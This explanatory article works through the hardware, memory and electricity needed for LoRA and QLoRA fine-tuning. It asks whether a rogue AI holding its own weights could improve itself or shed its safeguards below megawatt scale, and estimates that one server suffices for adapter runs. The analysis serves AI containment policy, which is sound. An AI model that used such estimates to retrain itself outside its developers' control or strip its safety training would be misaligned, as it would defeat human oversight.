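# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning on a small power budget, and what it means for denying compute to a rogue AI

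## What is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and what is a small power budget?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a family of methods that change how a trained AI model behaves by training a small set of parameters, often one or two per cent of the total or less, and leaving the rest unchanged. These methods let a small firm or a single person adapt a large model on modest hardware. They also matter for AI safety. One idea for containing an AI system that has escaped human control is to keep it away from large data centres. How much this would limit the system depends on what it could do with a handful of chips.

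### Weights and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most of them are arranged in large rectangular tables called matrices. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

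Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the model makes predictions, a formula measures the error, and a backward pass through the model calculates how changing each weight would affect that error. A procedure called the optimiser then uses these results, called gradients, to adjust the weights slightly. Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then uses much smaller datasets to shape the model's behaviour and skills. Developers use this stage to add safeguards, meaning refusals and other limits on what the model will do.

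Inference means running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, and the weights stay fixed. Thinking Machines calculates that training on a text takes three times as much arithmetic as inference on it, because training adds a backward pass that takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

Full fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model and updates every weight, and its main obstacle is memory. Alongside each weight, the accelerators (chips, usually GPUs, built for AI arithmetic) must hold a gradient and the optimiser's running averages, often at higher precision than the weight itself. Full fine-tuning therefore tends to need about ten times as many accelerators as inference on the same model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that full fine-tuning takes 16 gigabytes of memory per billion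 weights.

Storage was a second reason to look for an alternative to full fine-tuning, which produces a complete new model each time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and fills 350 gigabytes, so a company with a hundred customised versions would have to store 35 terabytes of nearly identical weights.

### LoRA and its relatives

The method that most people now use dates from 2021. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, built on earlier evidence that fine-tuning needs far fewer dimensions of change than a model has weights. They guessed that the change to each matrix would have a simple structure, which a much smaller set of numbers could capture. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W and learns the change as the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

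W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and dividing it by r lets a user try another rank without searching again for the right training step size. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts identical to the original. Training then updates only A and B.

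A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the number that full fine-tuning would train. Their product, BA, is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the adapter can change all 16.8 million weights, but not independently, because each row of the change is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. The proportions are similar over a whole model. Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion adapter parameters at rank 256 for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter) with eight billion weights. Scaled down to rank 16, that is about 44 million, or roughly half a per cent of the model.

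LoRA reduces arithmetic much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. The frozen weights still have to sit in memory, and every token still has to pass forward through them, with gradients flowing back. LoRA skips only the step that computes a gradient for each frozen weight. For the matrix above, full fine-tuning takes about 50.3 million multiplications per token and LoRA takes about 33.9 million, slightly more than two-thirds as many. The memory saving is larger. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

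A LoRA run produces an adapter, the small set of trained numbers in A and B. In one of the LoRA paper's GPT-3 set-ups, at rank 4, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised versions and the model they shared needed about 354 gigabytes in total. An operator can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another, or permanently add BA to W. The merged model is exactly as large and as fast as the original.

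QLoRA reduces the memory that the frozen model takes up. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored each frozen weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16 and trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on top. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. Trained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA spaces its 16 values close together near zero and further apart towards the ends. Each block of 64 weights has its own scaling constant. Whenever the calculation reaches a matrix, the accelerator expands the weights back to 16 bits and multiplies as usual. They fine-tuned a model of 65 billion weights this way on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, when it otherwise took more than 780 gigabytes.

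Other methods put the trainable numbers elsewhere. Adapter layers, an older design, are small extra modules between the model's existing layers. They slow the model down: Hu and colleagues measured delays of 20 to 30 per cent when GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, processed short texts one at a time. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors that go in front of the user's text as if they were additional words, and prefix tuning does something similar inside every layer. IA3 trains vectors that rescale the model's internal signals. BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, also covers one that updates only the layers that keep signals at a steady size. Few of these methods are still widely used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard, prompt and prefix tuning as niche techniques,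 and adapter layers as rarely used. The word "adapter" now usually means LoRA's A and B.

### Power, energy and the scale of AI hardware

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, in watts or kilowatts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, in kilowatt-hours. A graphics card that draws 575 watts uses 13.8 kilowatt-hours in a day. A limit on power does not by itself limit energy, because a machine can run for longer. Ten kilowatts for a hundred hours is the same energy as one megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) for one hour, so a small site can in principle do a larger site's work if the job fits in its memory and does not need to finish quickly.

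AI hardware spans more than six orders of magnitude in power, starting with consumer graphics cards. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 575 watts for the card alone and 1,000 watts for the computer around it. Bendle (2026), in *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*, still called it the best consumer card in October. For data centres, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts for each of its newest accelerators, named Rubin, in a four-chip configuration, against 700 watts for a Grace Hopper generation chip. NVIDIA lists its DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators of the generation before Rubin, at 14.5 kilowatts. A rack of 72 Rubin accelerators is allocated 227 kilowatts at its highest setting. This figure is a thermal design power, which NVIDIA defines as a level for planning cooling and wiring, so the rack can draw less in practice. For whole sites, NVIDIA assumes 40,000 Rubin accelerators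 per 100 megawatts, or about 400 per megawatt.

The power figures for the largest campuses are estimates by Epoch AI, an outside research group. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and the group expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads typically add another 20 to 40 per cent at peak.

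| Scale | Example | Accelerator memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer card | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 0.575 kW |
| One data-centre accelerator | Rubin | 288 GB | 1.8 kW |
| One eight-accelerator server | DGX B300 | 2.3 TB | 14.5 kW |
| One rack | Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 accelerators | 20.7 TB | 227 kW |
| A one-megawatt site | About 400 Rubin accelerators | About 115 TB | 1,000 kW |
| The largest AI campus, November 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | not published | About 1,037,000 kW |

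Other AI data centres are similar in size to New Carlisle. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

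A small power budget here means up to about 20 kilowatts. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, equates 140 kilowatts with the consumption of roughly a hundred homes, so 20 kilowatts is the consumption of about fourteen. That is enough for one DGX B300, or for two eight-accelerator servers from an older generation that uses less power. Sixteen chips at 700 watts draw 11.2 kilowatts, which leaves almost nine for everything else in the two servers. The newest eight-accelerator Rubin server needs about 24 kilowatts, so it would slightly exceed the budget unless its operator capped the chips' power. A conventional rack would also exceed it, since the design in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four DGX B300 servers in each rack, which takes about 56 kilowatts.

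A megawatt-scale site draws at least 1,000 kilowatts, which is fifty times the small budget, and New Carlisle's computers can draw about 52,000 times the small budget. At 20 kilowatts, it would take about 142 years to use as much energy as New Carlisle's computers can use in one day. Running for longer can therefore make up for the gap between a server and a small data centre, but not the gap between a server and the largest campuses. Better chips also let 20 kilowatts do more work. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Vera Rubin rack as from its GB200 predecessor when both run the same large model, so a limit written in kilowatts allows more computation with each generation of hardware.

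### The claim, and four meanings of "improve itself"

A rogue system is an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users. The claim at issue is that a rogue system cannot improve itself without access to megawatt-scale sites. If that were true, guarding a limited number of large, conspicuous sites would cap the abilities of any escaped system, even if nobody could find every server it ran on. The claim concerns improvements made by training, and it assumes the system holds a copy of its own weights, since otherwise it has nothing to fine-tune. Better software tools or more running copies could make a rogue system more effective without changing its weights.

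"Improve itself" can mean at least four things, and a system could manage some of them without the others.

A system *specialises in a task* when it gets better at one kind of work, such as operating a particular program or translating a particular language. It is not expected to improve at other work, and may get worse at it. Part of the gain may be elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that the model already had but did not reliably show.

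It can *shed safeguards*, removing the refusals and other limits that safety training added. This changes what the system will do but may not add any skill. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on how much the safeguards were blocking.

A model *becomes more able in general* if further training makes it better across a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike the ones it trained on. This is more demanding than specialising. A model that trains on programming puzzles and then solves more of them has specialised. If it also becomes better at planning, science and learning unfamiliar tools, it has become more able in general.

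Finally, a system can *build a stronger successor*, a different model that is more capable than itself. The obvious way is to pretrain a new model at a larger scale or with a better design. The rogue system's own weights may stay the same, and the successor is not guaranteed to share its aims.

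## How many accelerators and how much electricity does an adaptation run need?

A run needs enough accelerators to meet its memory requirements, and the amount of arithmetic determines how long it takes. Memory is the stricter limit because a longer run can make up for slow arithmetic but not for a model that does not fit in memory.

### Memory

The rule of thumb for full fine-tuning, 16 gigabytes per billion weights, is 16 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the weight in 16-bit form, two hold its gradient, and the other 12 hold three four-byte numbers for the optimiser. Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and its square, and uses both to set how far to move the weight. The third number is a 32-bit master copy of the weight, kept because many single steps are too small to register in 16 bits. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a technical report on an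 open-source system for post-training large models, also gives a total of 12 bytes for the optimiser.

LoRA removes most of this memory requirement. A frozen weight needs no gradient, master copy or running averages, so it takes only the two bytes for the weight itself. QLoRA stores the frozen weight in slightly more than four bits, or about 0.52 bytes. Each adapter parameter still takes the full 16 bytes in both methods, but an adapter with half a per cent as many parameters as the model adds only 0.08 bytes per model weight. In *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the LoRA adapters for a model of about seven billion weights had 10 to 81 million parameters, so they needed between 0.2 and 1.3 gigabytes.

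The table applies these figures to models of three sizes, each with an adapter half a per cent of the model's size. It gives the number of accelerators needed if they are H100s, which NVIDIA released in 2022 with 80 gigabytes of memory, or B300s, the 288-gigabyte chips in the DGX B300 server.

| Model | Method | Memory | H100s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 2 | 1 |
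| | LoRA | 17 GB | 1 | 1 |
| | QLoRA | 5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion weights | Full fine-tuning | 1,120 GB | 14 | 4 |
| | LoRA | 146 GB | 2 | 1 |
| | QLoRA | 42 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion weights | Full fine-tuning | 16,000 GB | 200 | 56 |
| | LoRA | 2,080 GB | 26 | 8 |
| | QLoRA | 596 GB | 8 | 3 |

A single DGX B300, which draws 14.5 kilowatts, can therefore hold in memory everything needed to fully fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model, and in theory one with about 140 billion weights. On a small power budget, parameter-efficient methods matter mainly for models above that size. Fully fine-tuning a trillion-weight model takes at least seven of these servers, which together draw about 100 kilowatts. That is five times the small budget but only a tenth of a megawatt.

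These counts are minimums because they leave out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs. Activations grow with the length of the texts and the number processed at once. Dettmers and colleagues measured a related use of memory, the gradients of the adapter's inputs, in a model of seven billion weights training on one text at a time. The 4-bit model took 5,048 megabytes, the adapter 26 and the input gradients 567. Gradient checkpointing reduced the input gradients to about 18 megabytes per text. It discards most intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Because the adapter takes up so little memory, shrinking it saves very little, and an operator who is short of memory gains more by shortening the texts.

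If activation memory is kept low, training with LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, according to Thinking Machines. Anyone who can run a model at a useful speed, including any AI system running on its own copied weights, therefore has most of the hardware needed to train an adapter for it.

### How QLoRA fits a weight into four bits

QLoRA combines a number format, a second round of compression and a safeguard against running out of memory. The format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), has 16 values spaced to suit the bell curve of trained weights. Dettmers and colleagues took these values from the curve's quantiles, so that each should represent about the same number of weights. They also reserved one value for exact zero.

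To compress a block of 64 weights, the software finds the largest absolute value in the block, divides every weight by it and records the nearest of the 16 NF4 values for each result. If the largest weight is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25. The nearest NF4 value is 0.246, and multiplying it by 0.08 gives 0.0197. The rounding error is permanent, but the adapter trains on top of the rounded model and can partly compensate for it.

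Each block also has to store its largest value as a scaling constant. A 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, an eighth of the size of the compressed model. Double quantisation compresses these constants in turn, to eight bits each, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them. The overhead falls to

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight,

which saves about three gigabytes on a model of 65 billion weights.

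Paged optimisers handle brief peaks in memory use, which occur when a batch contains unusually long texts. When the accelerator runs out of memory, the software moves the optimiser's numbers into the computer's ordinary memory, then moves them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues did not measure how much the paging itself slows training, because it happened rarely. In their tests on the 65-billion-weight model, paged optimisers ran as fast as ordinary ones at a batch size of 16.

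Their run on the 65-billion-weight model took 24 hours on a single 48-gigabyte card, and they fine-tuned a 33-billion-weight model in less than 12 hours on one consumer card. The datasets were small, and one of the most useful had about 9,000 examples. The result mattered in 2023 because the 65-billion-weight model was among the largest anyone could download. The largest open-weight models have since grown more than fortyfold.

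### Models with hundreds of billions of weights or more

The largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which keep most of their weights in separate blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. This keeps the arithmetic per token low, but any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them must stay in memory. Memory therefore limits these models much more than arithmetic does.

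One response is to keep the experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper per gigabyte than an accelerator's. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes using this method to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, with LoRA. The graphics cards handle the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other and make up a small share of the weights. The cards pass each token's numbers to the main processor, which runs them through the eight experts chosen for that token and returns the result. The backward pass takes the same route in reverse. The method needs about 70 gigabytes of memory on the cards, spread across two to four RTX 4090s, and 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory, which is about what 671 billion weights would take at two bytes each.

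Training this way is slow because the main processor manages only about 18 trillion operations per second, against a peak of nearly a thousand trillion for an H100. KVCache-AI measured 40 tokens per second. At that rate, a dataset of 20,000 examples of 512 tokens each takes about three days, and a billion tokens takes more than nine months. Training at the smaller scale did raise accuracy on a set of African medical multiple-choice questions from 58 to 79 per cent. KVCache-AI presents these tests, each on a single dataset of at most 20,000 examples, as evidence that the system functions. They do not establish how well the method would handle larger jobs.

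The alternative is to keep everything on accelerators and compress it. Two runs on GLM-5.2 show how much this saves. The model has 744 billion weights and uses about 40 billion of them per token. Both runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores it receives for its attempts at a task. Each scored attempt is called a rollout. Such a run needs memory both to generate rollouts and to train on them.

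RadixArk updated every weight on 64 GB300 accelerators, which are B300-generation chips paired with NVIDIA's own CPUs. Half of the accelerators generated rollouts and the other half trained the model. The optimiser's 12 bytes per weight came to about 279 gigabytes for each of the 32 training chips, which left no room for the weights and gradients. RadixArk therefore kept the optimiser's numbers on disk and loaded them in portions for each update, which is possible because the forward and backward passes never use them.

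Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* reports a LoRA run that fitted the training half onto one server of eight B200s, with 180 gigabytes each. The company, which builds AI evaluation tools, started from a version of the model with its experts in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. The frozen weights should have taken about 55 gigabytes per chip, but they took 110 because NVIDIA's software stored separate compressed copies for the forward and backward passes. NVFP4 gives each run of 16 neighbouring weights its own scaling constant, and the two passes need different constants because the forward pass multiplies along the rows of a matrix and the backward pass along its columns. Patronus AI deleted the copy for the backward pass and expanded the remaining one to 16 bits whenever that pass needed it. This cut the frozen weights to 56 gigabytes per chip but slowed the backward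 pass.

A second server of eight B200s generated the rollouts. At full load the two servers would draw nearly 29 kilowatts, almost 50 per cent over the small budget. One server might be enough if it alternated between training and generating rollouts, since two compressed copies of the weights would take about 112 of each chip's 180 gigabytes. Patronus AI separated the two jobs to avoid competition for memory and because the shared setup crashed when the adapter first moved from one job to the other. The model learned to play only one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, and its best version got 77 per cent of the way through.

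*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with LoRA on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, on the day of its release. LMSYS, an open-source AI organisation, worked on it with the developers of Miles. The run used a rank-32 adapter and 64 GB300s for 12 hours. On a test of 30 competition mathematics problems, the model went from 13 correct answers to 23 and was still improving when the time ran out. Generating rollouts took up to 225 gibibytes on each chip, and the trainer took about 155 as it started. Each chip had only 277 available, so the two jobs took turns, each giving up most of its memory while the other worked. A few weeks later LMSYS (2026) reported the same arrangement for Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights. RadixArk writes that models of this size fit on the cluster only because of LoRA.

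64 GB300s and their share of the rack draw roughly 125 kilowatts, six times the small budget. Much of that hardware was needed because the trainer used 16-bit weights, which take 5.6 terabytes for Kimi K3. The 4-bit weights take about 1.5 terabytes, and a DGX B300 has 2.3 terabytes of memory. A 4-bit trainer like Patronus AI's might therefore be able to train a model of this size on one server. This is an extrapolation from the memory figures, and it leaves less than a terabyte for activations, the adapter and the text being generated.

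### Arithmetic

The usual unit of training arithmetic is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as much, half of it to carry the error back to the layer before and half to work out each weight's gradient. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so the totals in FLOP per weight per token, apart from a small amount for the adapter, are:

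full fine-tuning: 2 (forward) + 2 (error) + 2 (weight gradients) = 6

LoRA: 2 (forward) + 2 (error) = 4

The error calculation has to stay, because an adapter in an early layer can only learn from an error signal that has passed back through all the frozen layers above it.

Gradient checkpointing reduces LoRA's proportional saving over full fine-tuning. In its fullest form, it repeats the forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to both methods. LoRA then takes 6 FLOP and full fine-tuning takes 8, so LoRA saves a quarter of the arithmetic instead of a third. QLoRA saves no further arithmetic because it expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying, and the expansion itself takes time.

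Even the theoretical saving does not always shorten training. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) timed LoRA and full fine-tuning on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre accelerator from 2020. LoRA took between 11 and 47 per cent longer in all six comparisons, which covered three models at two text lengths each. For GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, one forward and backward pass over four texts of 512 tokens took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning.

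In a small model, launching LoRA's extra multiplications takes more time than skipping gradients saves. A GPU is fastest when it does one very large multiplication, because thousands of arithmetic units can share the work. LoRA adds two thin multiplications beside each large one. They involve few operations, but the GPU launches them one after another, and each launch takes time while most of the arithmetic units are idle.

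Ko tested no model above 1.5 billion weights in these timings, and the penalty should shrink as models grow, because the large multiplications take longer while the time needed to launch a small multiplication stays about the same. The results for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, are consistent with this. LoRA's penalty fell from 36 per cent on texts of 512 tokens to 11 per cent on texts of 1,024. Ko also timed only the forward and backward passes, leaving out the optimiser's update, which needs much less computation with LoRA. The two-thirds ratio is therefore a fair estimate for a model of 70 billion weights, but too favourable for a model of one or two billion.

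### Electricity

An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training never reaches this peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, and 40 per cent of it is a reasonable assumption for a well-tuned run. Eight H100s then do

8 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP per day,

and the server that holds them draws about 10 kilowatts. Training an adapter for a dense model of 70 billion weights (one that uses every weight for every token) on a billion tokens takes

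4 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

or slightly more than a day. The electricity comes to about 246 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in a week. The table repeats the sum for two later servers, using NVIDIA's peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Server | Peak per chip (FLOP per second) | Power | FLOP per day at 40% of peak | Time for the run | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
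| Eight H100s | 0.99 × 10^15 | 10 kW | 2.7 × 10^20 | 25 hours | 246 kWh |
| Eight B300s | 2.25 × 10^15 | 14.5 kW | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours | 157 kWh |
| Eight Rubins | 4 × 10^15 | 24 kW | 1.1 × 10^21 | 6 hours | 146 kWh |

A Rubin server finishes the run four times as fast as an H100 server and uses 59 per cent as much electricity. That electricity saving is far smaller than the tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt that NVIDIA advertises from one generation to the next. NVIDIA's figure is for running models, where the newest chips can use 4-bit arithmetic, whereas ordinary LoRA training multiplies in 16 bits. Training at lower precision would capture more of the gain because, according to RadixArk, a GPU's peak rate roughly doubles each time the precision halves. One of RadixArk's 8-bit training recipes is generally available, but another 8-bit recipe and the 4-bit one are still in beta.

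A billion tokens is also a lot of text for an adapter. The 20,000 examples in KVCache-AI's largest tests come to about ten million tokens, a hundredth as much. Training the 70-billion-weight model on those would take eight H100s about 15 minutes and use about 2.5 kilowatt-hours. Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic for their size because each token uses only some of their weights. GLM-5.2 is ten times as large as the dense 70-billion-weight model but uses only 40 billion weights per token, so training an adapter for it on a billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, little more than half the dense model's figure. Pretraining a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 22,500 times as much arithmetic as training an adapter for it on a billion tokens.

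Offloading to ordinary memory saves on hardware but uses more electricity per token. KVCache-AI gives no power figure, but a workstation with a server processor and two large graphics cards might average 1.5 kilowatts. At 40 tokens per second, it would use about 10 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. The H100 server in the calculation above uses about 0.25, even though its model requires more arithmetic per token.

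Published measurements of real runs are scarce, and few researchers measure electricity use at the wall. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (Avinash, 2025) tested a small model on small hardware, fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on an RTX 4060, a consumer card with eight gigabytes of memory. Three runs on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers processed between 360 and 628 tokens per second. The most demanding run used texts of up to 2,048 tokens and almost filled the card's memory.

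Avinash puts the energy at 0.15 to 0.32 joules per token, but assumed the power draw instead of measuring it. The card's driver did not report power, so the estimates multiply the running time by either 95 watts, a guess at typical draw, or 115 watts, the card's limit. They exclude the electricity used by the rest of the computer. The comparisons between runs are also weak evidence about what makes training efficient. Avinash credits a paged optimiser with a 25 per cent gain in speed, but that run also had a larger batch and longer texts than the baseline, and either could explain the difference.

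The absolute figures still help check the 40 per cent assumption. At 95 watts, the RTX 4060 runs used 8 to 14 times as much energy per FLOP as in the H100 calculation. Part of the gap comes from the cheaper chip and part from small batches and untuned software. If the 70-billion-weight run used ten times as much energy as calculated, it would need about 2,460 kilowatt-hours, which a 20-kilowatt supply delivers in about five days. The run would take longer but stay within the small power budget.

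The next table converts the running times of published runs into electricity use. The figures for single cards cover the card alone, and a whole computer might draw twice as much. The power of the 64 GB300s is estimated from the draw of a full rack.

| Run | Model | Hardware and time | Assumed power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avinash, longest run | 1.5 billion weights, LoRA | One RTX 4060, 58 minutes | 95 W | 0.09 kWh |
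| Ko | 7 billion weights, LoRA | One A6000, 7 hours 17 minutes | 300 W | 2.2 kWh |
| Dettmers and colleagues | 65 billion weights, QLoRA | One 48 GB card, 24 hours | 300 W | 7.2 kWh |
| RadixArk | 744 billion weights, full reinforcement learning | 64 GB300s, about 7.3 hours | 125 kW | About 900 kWh |
| LMSYS | 2.8 trillion weights, LoRA reinforcement learning | 64 GB300s, 12 hours | 125 kW | About 1,500 kWh |

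The time for the RadixArk run is its 100 steps multiplied by the median step time of 263 seconds. The two reinforcement learning runs used different models and tasks, so their energy figures do not show how much LoRA saves, but they do indicate the scale of energy use. A 20-kilowatt supply delivers 1,500 kilowatt-hours in about three days, so the Kimi K3 run exceeds the small budget because of the memory it occupied, not the electricity it used.

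### Reinforcement learning and the cost of rollouts

Supervised fine-tuning trains on existing examples of the desired output, but in reinforcement learning the model must first generate the text it trains on, usually many times over. Patronus AI generated 16 attempts for each prompt, and RadixArk generated eight for each coding task.

Generating a token takes half as many FLOP as training on it with LoRA (2 per weight instead of 4), because it needs only a forward pass. But generation uses the chips less efficiently. A model generates text one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for every new token. The arithmetic units sit idle much of that time. Training processes all the tokens of a finished text together, which keeps the units busy. Engines that generate many texts at once recover some of the lost efficiency,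 because each reading of the weights serves all of them.

If generation reaches 10 per cent of the chips' peak and training reaches 40 per cent, then, in arbitrary units of time, generating a token takes 2/0.1 = 20, LoRA training takes 4/0.4 = 10 and full fine-tuning takes 6/0.4 = 15. The whole cycle takes 30 units with LoRA and 35 with full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore saves a third of the training time but only a seventh of the total, and rollouts take two-thirds of the LoRA run. The percentages are only illustrative, but RadixArk also reports that generating rollouts takes most of the running time.

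LoRA does not reduce the work of generating rollouts, which still pass through every layer of the original model, with the adapter's small multiplications added. RadixArk divides each cycle into generating rollouts, training on them and sending the updated weights back to the chips that generate. LoRA makes the training step lighter, and only the adapter has to be sent back, instead of the whole model. For Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, sending a full update the ordinary way takes almost a minute.

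Some of the electricity is wasted. Training methods of this kind learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so a group of attempts that all earn the same score teaches the model nothing, and Miles can discard it. Attempts also vary greatly in length, and if the chips wait for the slowest one before training starts, most of them sit idle. RadixArk avoids this by generating and training at the same time on separate chips, but a very small site may not have enough chips to do so. Tasks that involve tools add more waiting. An attempt in the GLM-5.2 run could last an hour, and part of that time was spent running commands outside the model.

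Lower precision reduces the time and hardware that rollouts need. LMSYS (2026) compared number formats on eight B200s with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion weights. Rollouts took less time in 8-bit and 4-bit formats than in 16-bit, and scores rose along nearly the same curve. *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (LMSYS, 2026) describes a 4-bit method that lets one server generate rollouts for models of about a terabyte, which previously required several servers.

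These savings do not always combine with LoRA. When Patronus AI put an adapter on the 4-bit experts of GLM-5.2, two of the usual methods for speeding up generation stopped working. One records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it without launching each one separately, and the other merges the adapter's multiplications with the model's own. Patronus AI recovered about a factor of 15 by running many rollouts in parallel, but had no other way left to speed up generation. Each training step had to wait for the rollouts, so slow generation lengthened every cycle of the run.

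## How much can a small set of trained parameters learn?

An adapter often has about 0.5% as many parameters as its model. If that were too few to learn anything substantial, low-power LoRA runs would add little to what a rogue system could do. Early comparisons with full fine-tuning had conflicting results, largely because the training data differed in how much information they contained.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

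Hu and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues both reported that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that whether LoRA matched full fine-tuning depended on the data. They trained Llama-2-7B with both methods on two kinds of material. One was raw text, up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. The other was questions with answers, 73 million tokens of programming and 103 million of maths, which the model went through several times.

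LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning when trained on raw text. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 per cent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4 per cent, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. When trained on questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, with 49.8 per cent against 49.7. Lower ranks still scored lower at programming, with 35.8 per cent at rank 16 and 41.7 at rank 64.

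Thinking Machines looked for the boundary between these results by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model, on instruction-following and reasoning data with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For every combination it tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so an experiment that uses one rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. The company compared prediction error on text instead of test scores, because error changes smoothly enough to show where two methods begin to differ.

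High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed almost the same curve. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Running out of capacity slowed their learning but didn't stop it.

The match also depended on which layers had adapters. Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines got much better results from adapting the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's weights. An attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 0.24 billion, so adapter size does not explain the difference. This may be because, in a short run, each layer influences the result roughly in proportion to its number of weights, and attention layers have fewer.

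On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples processed per step) grew, and a higher rank did not help. This is probably because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which responds to training differently from a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches. The disadvantage therefore matters less to someone with a single server than to operators of large clusters, who use big batches to keep many chips busy.

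In reinforcement learning, the rank hardly mattered. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and rewarded correct answers. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The company avoided Qwen models for this test because their pretraining had included data that improve maths, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. It used Qwen3-8B for a larger run on harder problems, where LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning again improved at almost the same rate. With either method, the model learned to write longer solutions, check its work and backtrack. Li and colleagues report that LoRA also matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B when rewards were based on human preferences.

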